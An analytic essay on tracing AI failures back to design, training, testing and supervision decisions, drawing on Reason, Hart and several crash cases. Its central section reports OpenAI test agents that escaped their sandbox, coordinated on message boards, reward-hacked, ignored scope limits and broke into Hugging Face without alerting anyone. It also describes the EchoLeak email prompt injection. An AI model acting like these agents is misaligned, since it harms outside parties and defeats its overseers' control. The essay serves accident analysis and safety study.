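# Tracing responsibility for AI failures to earlier design choices

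## What it means for an earlier choice to cause a later AI failure

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does harm, people look first at the final decision, which is the last choice that the software or a person supervising it made before the harm. Upstream decisions are the earlier ones, including how engineers trained the system, what they allowed it to do, how they tested it, and who would monitor it. Tracing responsibility means working back from the final decision to the upstream ones and asking which of them mattered and how. Accident investigators have long done this in fields such as aviation and medicine. Courts and moral philosophers have their own methods, and people who evaluate AI systems are now developing theirs.

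Suppose an automated car is passing parked vans beside a school when a child runs out from behind them. The car is going too fast to stop, so it can either hit the child or swerve into an oncoming cyclist. Months earlier, a team at the company had set how fast its cars should pass parked vehicles near a school. With a slower setting, the car would have stopped in time and avoided the choice between two collisions. Someone who reviews only the last moment will miss that earlier decision. They will ask whether the car swerved the right way, and may well conclude that the software picked the lesser harm.

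In January 2026, American investigators took up a related case, described in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old who was crossing in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo defended the braking in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), saying the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

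That is a serious defence of the final decision, but it leaves out the approach, because the imaginary human starts from the same situation the car was in. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a broader investigation. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) set out to examine whether the car had used appropriate caution given the school, the hour and the children nearby, and how Waymo's system is meant to behave in school zones generally. A regulator can also examine a speed policy without waiting for a crash. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026), NHTSA was evaluating a petition in October 2026 which claimed that Tesla's driverless taxis go too fast near schools, but had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation.

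### Four questions about one crash

"Who was responsible?" can mean several different questions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer examines in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain's job made him responsible for his passengers' safety. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense of having caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible, and storms can be responsible in this sense too. The courts held him legally responsible, and he was morally responsible for the deaths. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI. Under its conditions, each question could identify a different party as responsible for the school-street crash.

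Porter and colleagues suggest a deliberately low bar for what counts as a cause of harm. A cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The speed setting, the swerve and the parked van that blocked the view all qualify, and software can too. Calling something a cause in this sense doesn't by itself imply that anyone is to blame. But people may still hear it as blame, and Porter and colleagues report that NHS England has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all for this reason.

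Moral responsibility requires more than causation. The person must have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care. Suppose a product manager raised the driving software's speed near schools to shorten journeys, after engineers had warned against it. The manager meets every condition. The software meets none of them on this account, because it cannot choose to act differently. Ordinary people apply these conditions less strictly. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), an experiment on bail decisions, participants gave AI systems and humans similar amounts of causal responsibility and blame, although they assigned more authority and obligation to the humans. An inquiry guided by public opinion could therefore blame the software without examining the human choices behind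 it.

Legal liability may fall on yet another party. Under vicarious liability, the manager's employer may have to pay compensation for what the manager did in the course of the job, even if nobody else at the company knew about the setting. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously liable without having contributed causally. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is compatible with this if the law requires that someone caused the harm but not always that the party who pays did.

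The party best placed to prevent the next crash might be a firm that supplies maps to several fleets and could mark school hours for all of them with one update. The firm broke no duty, and few people would call its omission a cause of this crash. Porter and colleagues' closest category is role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that go with a position. Unlike blame, it is forward-looking. They add that such a duty should be clear, and achievable with the abilities and support the holder has. Being able to prevent a harm does not mean already having a duty to prevent it, but a regulator or a contract could give the map firm that duty.

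### Active failures and latent conditions

The usual terms for the difference between the swerve and the speed setting come from the psychologist James Reason's model of how accidents get through a system's defences. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) defines active failures as unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. They include slips, mistakes and deliberate breaches of procedure, and their effect is direct and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers. They may lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger.

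*Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, a definition by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, gives the example of a nurse who programs an intravenous pump wrongly. The nurse's mistake is the active failure. It was made more likely by a latent condition, the hospital's earlier decision to buy several different types of pump. If the hospital only retrained that nurse, other nurses would still have to use the same mix of pumps.

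Two features of Reason's account matter for AI. He allows that the decision behind a latent condition may have been sensible; buying a second type of pump could have been good value. Tracing a failure to an earlier decision therefore does not show that the decision was a mistake. He also denies that the earlier decision is ever the only cause. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) attributes the disasters it discusses to many factors that came together, "each one necessary but singly insufficient" to bring about the catastrophe.

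Reason wrote about people who work directly with a system. Applying his terms to AI means counting an AI system's own final decision, such as to swerve or delete a file, as an active failure. The term then describes where in the sequence the error happened, without implying that the system was careless in the way a person can be.

### The upstream decisions behind an AI system

Many of the newer failures involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on the world, for instance by running code or making purchases. An agent's trajectory is the full step-by-step record of its run: its inputs, written reasoning, actions and their results. Much of what shapes the agent's final decision happens before the trajectory begins. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists many of these influences and treats the agent's visible errors as the last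 link in a chain. Adding decisions about oversight, testing and release gives six main kinds of influence.

The earliest choices concern training data and rewards. Developers fit a model to a large body of text, then often use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Training does not protect anything the score leaves out. If the score includes users' approval, and users prefer agreeable answers to correct ones, the model drifts towards flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had this defect. The company explained, in a statement quoted by Ezell and colleagues, that several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the problem in combination. Reason's point about sensible decisions applies almost exactly to this case.

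The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before every conversation. It can be changed quickly, and a change reaches every user at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been modified to direct a specific response on a political topic.

An AI system's tools and permissions affect how much damage an error can do. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. If the agent had been given read-only permission, the same misjudgement would have produced only a bad suggestion. The code around the model, which developers call scaffolding, also affects the damage because it passes inputs to the model, carries the model's commands to the tools, and can block either.

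Supervision covers who watches the system, what they can see, and whether they can stop it in time. A company that relies on a driver to take the wheel at once has made a supervision decision, and a poor one if the driver does not have enough time. If an AI agent's rules exist only as text, compliance depends on the agent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent needs something like a human operator's written procedure, including when to stop and ask for help, and that developers must turn this procedure into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

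A tester can cause a failure by setting a task that has no permitted solution. This is easy to overlook because tests are supposed to find failures. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews 22 incidents, and in six of them the documents show that the agent could not have completed its task within the limits set for it. For nine more, the reports do not give enough information to tell. The true number may therefore be higher than six, but 22 incidents chosen for their good documentation are weak evidence of how common the problem is among agents in general.

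Finally, developers decide who to release the system to, when, and on what evidence. GPT-4o's flattery was already a flaw in the model, but it became a problem for users only when OpenAI released the update.

### Certain, likelier, or unguarded

An investigator who has listed the upstream decisions still has to establish what each one did. An upstream decision can be related to the final one in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

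An earlier choice can leave a system with only harmful options. When the child ran out, every option open to the car ended in a collision, and better judgement in the last second could only have changed who got hurt. To establish this, an investigator has to show that every available option would have led to harm. Fewer cases qualify than it might seem. An agent with an impossible task is under pressure, but it can usually still avoid harm by stopping and reporting that it cannot finish. In 13 of the 22 incidents in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, the agent carried on, according to the sources.

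Often the earlier decision only makes the bad choice more likely. The mixed pumps did not force the nurse to make the choice she did, and a reward for approval does not determine any single answer. A single run is weak evidence of a cause, since the same system might have failed without the suspected influence. Comparing the number of failures in many runs with the influence and many without it gives better evidence.

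An earlier choice can also cause a failure by removing, or never building, a barrier that would have stopped the harm. The AI's final decision may be no worse and no more probable than before, but nothing catches it. An example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. On the public evidence, Ezell and colleagues conclude that the scaffolding detected neither the malicious text coming in nor the private data going out. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. To show that a missing barrier caused a failure, an investigator has to show that the barrier would have worked on that occasion and in time, so the lack of a filter that would have missed the email anyway does not count as a cause.

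Reason's account already includes two of these relations. He says latent conditions either provoke errors in the workplace or leave long-lasting holes in the defences; that is, they make the bad choice likelier or remove a barrier. He does not separately name the case in which no good choice remains. That case needs its own name because studying the final decision is least informative there.

One decision can do all three. The high speed near the school made a collision certain for a child who stepped out close to the car. It also made collisions more likely over a year of driving. And if a remote operator was supposed to step in, the speed left the operator too little time to do so.

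### The case for the last actor

Many people will resist tracing a failure to earlier choices, because whoever acts last, knowing the facts, seems responsible for the result, while the people further back only gave them the opportunity. Hart and his co-author Tony Honoré defended a version of this view. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) explains that, for them, a free, deliberate and informed human act, intended to exploit a situation someone else created, breaks the causal connection to that earlier person. In their example, one man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. The flames are about to die when a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Most people name the second man as the cause, but they would name the first if a light breeze had fanned the flames instead.

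Experiments support this. When the psychologist McClure and colleagues tested the fire story, participants rated a person who fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind. Later studies found the same preference for voluntary acts even when the act and the physical event were equally likely to produce the harm. British judges similarly distinguish conduct that "sets the stage" from conduct that is "instrumental" in what happens. Some legal scholars think that appeals to common sense hide the judges' real reasons, and Jane Stapleton calls such appeals "an empty slogan". Still, the intuition is partly right, because it treats the last person to act as someone who could have refused and spares everyone else from answering for whatever others do with their work.

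A later act breaks the causal chain only if it is human, free and informed. If Porter and colleagues are right that AI systems do not act voluntarily, an AI system's final decision is more like a breeze that spreads a fire than a man who deliberately pours petrol on it. A human supervisor's act meets the conditions only if the supervisor had enough time and understanding to act differently. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and the safety driver alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but object that the blame stopped there, with the nearest human serving as a "moral crumple zone" who absorbed the blame for everyone upstream.

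People do not always pick the latest act as the cause, either. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that Summers describes, a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from a receptionist's desk, and the receptionist runs out. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant is allowed to. On a scale from minus 3 to plus 3, participants rated the claim that the professor caused the problem at 2.2, and the claim that the assistant did at minus 1.2. They treated the act that broke a rule as the cause, even though it was no more unusual than the other. By the same pattern, people would be more likely to name the speed setting as the cause of the crash if they learned that it broke the company's own safety rules.

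The intuition is strongest when a person knowingly exploits a weakness. If someone steals data by planting hidden instructions in an email to an AI assistant, nobody would say that the assistant's developers stole it. But the theft succeeded partly because the assistant had no filter for such instructions, and the developers are the ones who can add one.

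## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, traced backwards

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without any person telling them to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack, and many of them had tasks they could not solve. The break-in traces back to a series of decisions that people at OpenAI had made over the previous weeks and months.

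Most of the evidence comes from a technical report by OpenAI and from a blog post that came out with it on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An outside account appeared the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and it worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In reverse order, the main events were these:

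| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
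| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a shared server, and rebuilds it |
| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff advise that the test run need not stop |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the shared server |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |

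### The break-in

OpenAI says that over three days, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They got in with the help of login credentials that users had left exposed online. In under 13 hours, they went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

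METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but had reduced safeguards in these tests. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

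The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of finding one another, they had a way to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This is an extreme case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

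OpenAI did not notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### The restart on 7 July

The most recent upstream decision was to restart the tests. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed Artifactory, the shared server where they could install software packages. Staff investigating the crash found that agents had gained administrator control. Staff took the server offline, rebuilt it, removed a login that many agents shared, and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests then resumed. The earliest agents in METR's records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. By 00:06 the next day,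 agents were on the open internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

The repair fixed specific flaws but did not change whatever had led the agents to look for flaws. The agents still had the same kind of tasks and the same reasons to cheat, and they found flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about.

The restart was a but-for cause of the break-in, meaning the break-in would not have happened without it. Even a very careful restart would have been a but-for cause if the agents had still escaped, so whether the decision was bad depends on what the people who made it knew or could have found out. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or of how significant the communication between agents was, but other people at the company had already seen the board.

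### Two earlier warnings

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but the responders found evidence of this only after the crash in July.

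About a month before that alert, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts both among the warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

So at least two groups of staff had seen the message board before the restart, and the people in charge of the July response either had not heard about it or had not understood it. This is a latent condition in Reason's sense. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. It is now writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

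It is harder to say what would have happened if staff had stopped the run on 27 June. They might have patched the server and started again a few days later, as they did in July, with much the same result. Stopping would have prevented the attack only if it had led someone to ask why agents in separate test environments were leaving each other messages.

### Safeguards and monitors left off

OpenAI ran these tests without several protections that are in the versions its customers use: classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, system prompts that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen.

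Leaving out the classifiers made sense because the test was supposed to measure the most a model could do, and a filter that blocked hacking would have hidden that. But it made the test environment's isolation much more important, and that isolation was incomplete by design. Agents needed to install software, so they could reach a server that had internet access. OpenAI says these controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

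The lack of reasoning monitors is harder to defend. Models like these write out their reasoning as they work, and OpenAI already had software that scanned this text for signs of trouble. The company used it on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The software could have monitored the reasoning without blocking anything, so it need not have lowered the models' scores. OpenAI says this was because it had focused its monitoring more on internal coding work than on research workloads.

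### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%). Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

Many of the 198 tasks are probably impossible, though some may just be very hard. Each task names one weakness that the agent is allowed to use, and it is not always clear in advance whether that weakness can lead to a working attack. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs in the test cannot be attacked in the intended way. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

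OpenAI describes these as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". An agent could always have stopped, but it could not succeed by correctly reporting that the task had no solution. OpenAI is now expanding the training that rewards models for such reports.

The 93% figure doesn't by itself show that impossible tasks caused the misconduct. An agent that cannot solve its task keeps running after others have finished, so it has more time to come across a message board. OpenAI also gave some agents much larger reasoning budgets than its customers get, and the agents that reasoned most were more likely to take part. Part of the effect could come from long runs. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could give agents the same tasks and budgets but let only some of them pass by reporting that a task is impossible.

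The agents' own records contain more direct evidence. METR found that the agent that set up the main board had first concluded that its task could not be solved as intended. In its first message to the other agents, it asked for ideas.

### What training had rewarded

The research model's reinforcement learning took place earlier, in May and June, and made rewarded behaviour more common. OpenAI found that some of the rewarded attempts were cheating. One agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original, copied it, and was rewarded. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded.

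The second task was not the only one that could not be done with the tools provided. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but it had no internet access, so it tried to get online through the package server. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note on the same server asking whether anyone had it. The note was the first message on the first board. OpenAI did not intend to set impossible tasks, and says that at the scale of its training it is difficult to ensure every problem can be solved as intended.

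To see whether such behaviour grew, OpenAI used AI monitors to search the records of past runs. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began because it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and they carried the habit over to places where the tool was switched off.

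This is what one would expect if the rewards were teaching the model to probe. But a model also becomes more capable during training, so it might probe more just because it has become better at probing. Training a second model without the faulty rewards would show which explanation is right, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. It says only that the reinforced behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

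Training also makes the missed warning in May look more serious. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July came from a model that had trained while the earlier board and the internet access existed. If the model learned from them, the failure to act in late May left a security hole open and also let training continue for weeks in an environment where using the hole could be rewarded.

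### OpenAI's tests after the event

OpenAI built a new test to estimate how much difference its missing safeguards would have made. The test measures how often a model compromises infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. With the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get, this can happen over 100 times less often.

Because it compares runs with and without the safeguards, the result is good evidence that the way OpenAI set up its agents mattered a lot, and that the model's training was not the only factor. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no absolute rates, so the drop could be from 50% of runs to less than 0.5%, or from 1% to less than 0.01%. OpenAI describes the software as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of its coding agent, Codex, in another. It also doesn't say which model it tested, and on 25 July it stopped running the one that led the attack.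 Since the prompt and the software changed together, the result doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

A hundredfold drop might have cut the number of attackers from 700 to seven, but even that might not have protected Hugging Face. One agent found the exposed credentials and the first way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another was the first to run its own commands there. Hundreds followed because they could read about it on the board. Seven agents might have been enough, or they might have made no progress without the others' help.

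OpenAI says that its current reasoning monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The team would have had plenty of time to shut down the run if it had decided to. But when a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, staff investigated and the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitors would have prevented the break-in only if staff had also had a rule like this or shown better judgement than they did in June.

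Hindsight may also make the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI improved the monitoring it used to search past runs so that it would catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. If the everyday monitor has the same improvements, its success on this case is weaker evidence that it would catch something new. OpenAI also does not report how many false alarms the monitor would raise on ordinary runs, and staff who get too many will start to dismiss them without checking.

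### Agents that went on and agents that refused

The agents' written reasoning shows that they were not bound to attack, despite the many causes behind their actions. Many recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and carried on. One decided to continue after writing: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another noted that it should not harm real systems without permission, and paused. When a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation.

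Other agents refused. One saw on the board that agents were getting into Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical," adding, "We won't." Some rejected particular tactics. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

Few agents refused, though. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

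So the upstream decisions did not make the attack certain for every agent. Some declined, although the agents were mostly copies of one model with the same training and similar tasks. In the terms used earlier, the training and the tasks made the bad choice more likely, and the missing monitors and the restart left it unguarded.

A developer who launches tens of thousands of agents can make it almost certain that some agent will do something that nearly all of them would avoid. If each agent had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of starting an attack, and 20,000 agents ran independently, the chance that at least one would start an attack would be 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^20,000, or about 98%. The real probabilities are unknown, and the agents are no longer independent once they have a message board, because one agent can share a discovery that leads hundreds of others to join in.

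### How rare was it?

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names three: impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goals. This explanation resembles Reason's account of how disasters happen.

Although an attack by 700 agents on an outside company was certainly rare, the conditions that contributed to it were not. More than a fifth of the test's tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the models to be persistent. Agents had been improvising message boards since May, and they rebuilt one within a day of the restart. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models generally tended to do this. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also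 hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's list of three also includes no decision about supervision, although the same report records the June alert and the July restart.

The company's technical report and blog post differ by one word in describing the warnings. According to the technical report, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the blog post, they "should have". "Could" means only that a different response was possible, while "should" implies that the company failed to meet a standard, and Porter and colleagues require such a failure for blame. Neither document identifies whose standard it was or which person fell short of it. Axios and Forlini both quote the "could have" version.

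### What the outside inquiry could not reach

METR and Redwood did not settle such questions, because their agreement with OpenAI focused them on the final decisions. The agreement set seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and thought. The formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. They read only one agent's record from before the server was rebuilt.

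The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI investigated and responded. METR itself had proposed the first two as topics for such inquiries. Only one of the seven questions, whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed, concerned an upstream decision, and OpenAI had asked for it to be added. The investigators answered yes, because impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

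Accident investigators call the point where they stop tracing causes back their stop rule. Here the company under investigation set it, which affects how far each link in the chain can be trusted. Two accounts largely agree on the agents' choices and the role of the impossible tasks. The evidence for the faulty rewards, the missing monitors, the June advice and the restart is essentially OpenAI's own. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit.

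The investigation also had practical limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, though the company invited them back twice and gave them more data each time. They could not run the research model, so they could not test whether the agents would still attack if one condition changed. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 agent records, most of them extremely long. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of its drafting choices.

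None of this makes OpenAI's account wrong, and much of the account is unflattering to the company. But it reports some earlier decisions without explaining them. The technical report covers the June advice in a single sentence. An investigator would need to read the on-call staff's messages from that day and interview them to find out whether they misread the danger, lacked the authority to stop the run, or worried about delaying it.

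## How accident investigators find causes in design and management

Most research on tracing accidents back to design and management draws on one of three methods: James Reason's layers of defence, Jens Rasmussen's AcciMap and Nancy Leveson's STAMP. The methods differ in what counts as a cause and how far back to look, so two competent teams using different methods can study the same accident and recommend different repairs.

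The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a good case for comparing them. Investigators had access to the Uber test car's record of what its software detected and planned, and to video of the operator.

### The crash in Tempe

Just before ten at night on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crossing. A Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in its November 2019 report.

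| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; never predicts that she will enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
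| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looking down until about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Has not yet braked |

The software discarded its record of an object's movements whenever it reclassified the object. Because it kept reclassifying Herzberg, it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

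The one-second delay was deliberate. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. It defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or more abruptly than a set limit. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the second was up, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, so it would never brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

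The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the company had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested the same model on a closed course, where the car either avoided a moving dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

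Vasquez was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

### Layers of defence

Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. Harm gets through when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. An investigator using the model lists the barriers that should have stopped the harm, finds how each one failed, and looks for the latent conditions that caused the failure.

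In Tempe, the software's ability to recognise a pedestrian and its emergency braking were two barriers against a crash. The Volvo's own braking, the operator, and the supervisors who could check on the operator should have backed them up. Uber had removed some barriers altogether. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

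*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, criticises the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism is fair to the picture, because holes that drift into line suggest bad luck, but less fair to Reason's written account, in which latent conditions come from decisions. The failures in Tempe were also connected. Uber's engineers delayed the braking because they counted on the operator, so the braking offered the least protection when the operator was not looking. Multiplying the separate chances of each barrier failing would have badly underestimated the risk.

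Reason's model also gives investigators little guidance on what counts as a hole. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann tried to fix this with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), developed from American naval aviation accidents. HFACS turns the model into a coding scheme with four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. The standard version divides these into 19 categories. Analysts assign each factor in an accident report to a category, so they can count how often, say, poor supervision appears across hundreds of accidents.

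An HFACS analyst would probably code Vasquez's use of a phone as a violation, since Uber banned it. Complacency would be a precondition, the failure to watch the video footage would come under supervision, and the decision to use one operator under organisational influences. Even the first of these codes takes judgement, because Shappell and Wiegmann separate exceptional violations from routine ones, which are habitual and which supervisors tolerate. An analyst who finds a routine violation therefore also examines the supervisors' role. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. That suggests a habit, but Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the rest, so it doesn't seem to have tolerated the violations.

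The scheme fits the software less well. Its creators had pilots in mind, so the unsafe act at the bottom level is a human's, and a machine's behaviour normally counts as part of the technological environment. An analyst would therefore classify the delayed braking as a condition under which Vasquez made her mistake. To study an AI agent, an analyst would need to put the agent's own actions at the bottom level, because otherwise the scheme would lead every inquiry to focus on the nearest person.

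### Rasmussen's map of decisions

Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, wanted investigators to look beyond the organisation that had the accident. His AcciMap diagram has six levels: government; regulators and industry associations; local government and company management; technical and operational management; physical events and people's actions; and equipment and surroundings. An analyst places each decision or event at its level and draws arrows to whatever it influenced.

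A map of the Tempe crash would put Arizona's executive orders at the top, because they let companies test automated cars with a person inside without first applying to the state. The next level would be the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, which asked developers for safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The third would be Uber's management, which had no safety division and whose head of operations also had to act as safety manager. The fourth would include the switched-off Volvo braking, the one-second delay and the unwatched video. The bottom level would include the software's errors, Vasquez's glances and Herzberg's decision to cross, which the NTSB thought might have been due to the methamphetamine in her blood.

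The bottom level would include the road's median, where decorative brick paving looked like a path although signs prohibited crossing there. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB did not list the bricks as a cause and could not establish how Herzberg had reached that spot, so the map should show them as a possible influence, without an arrow to her decision.

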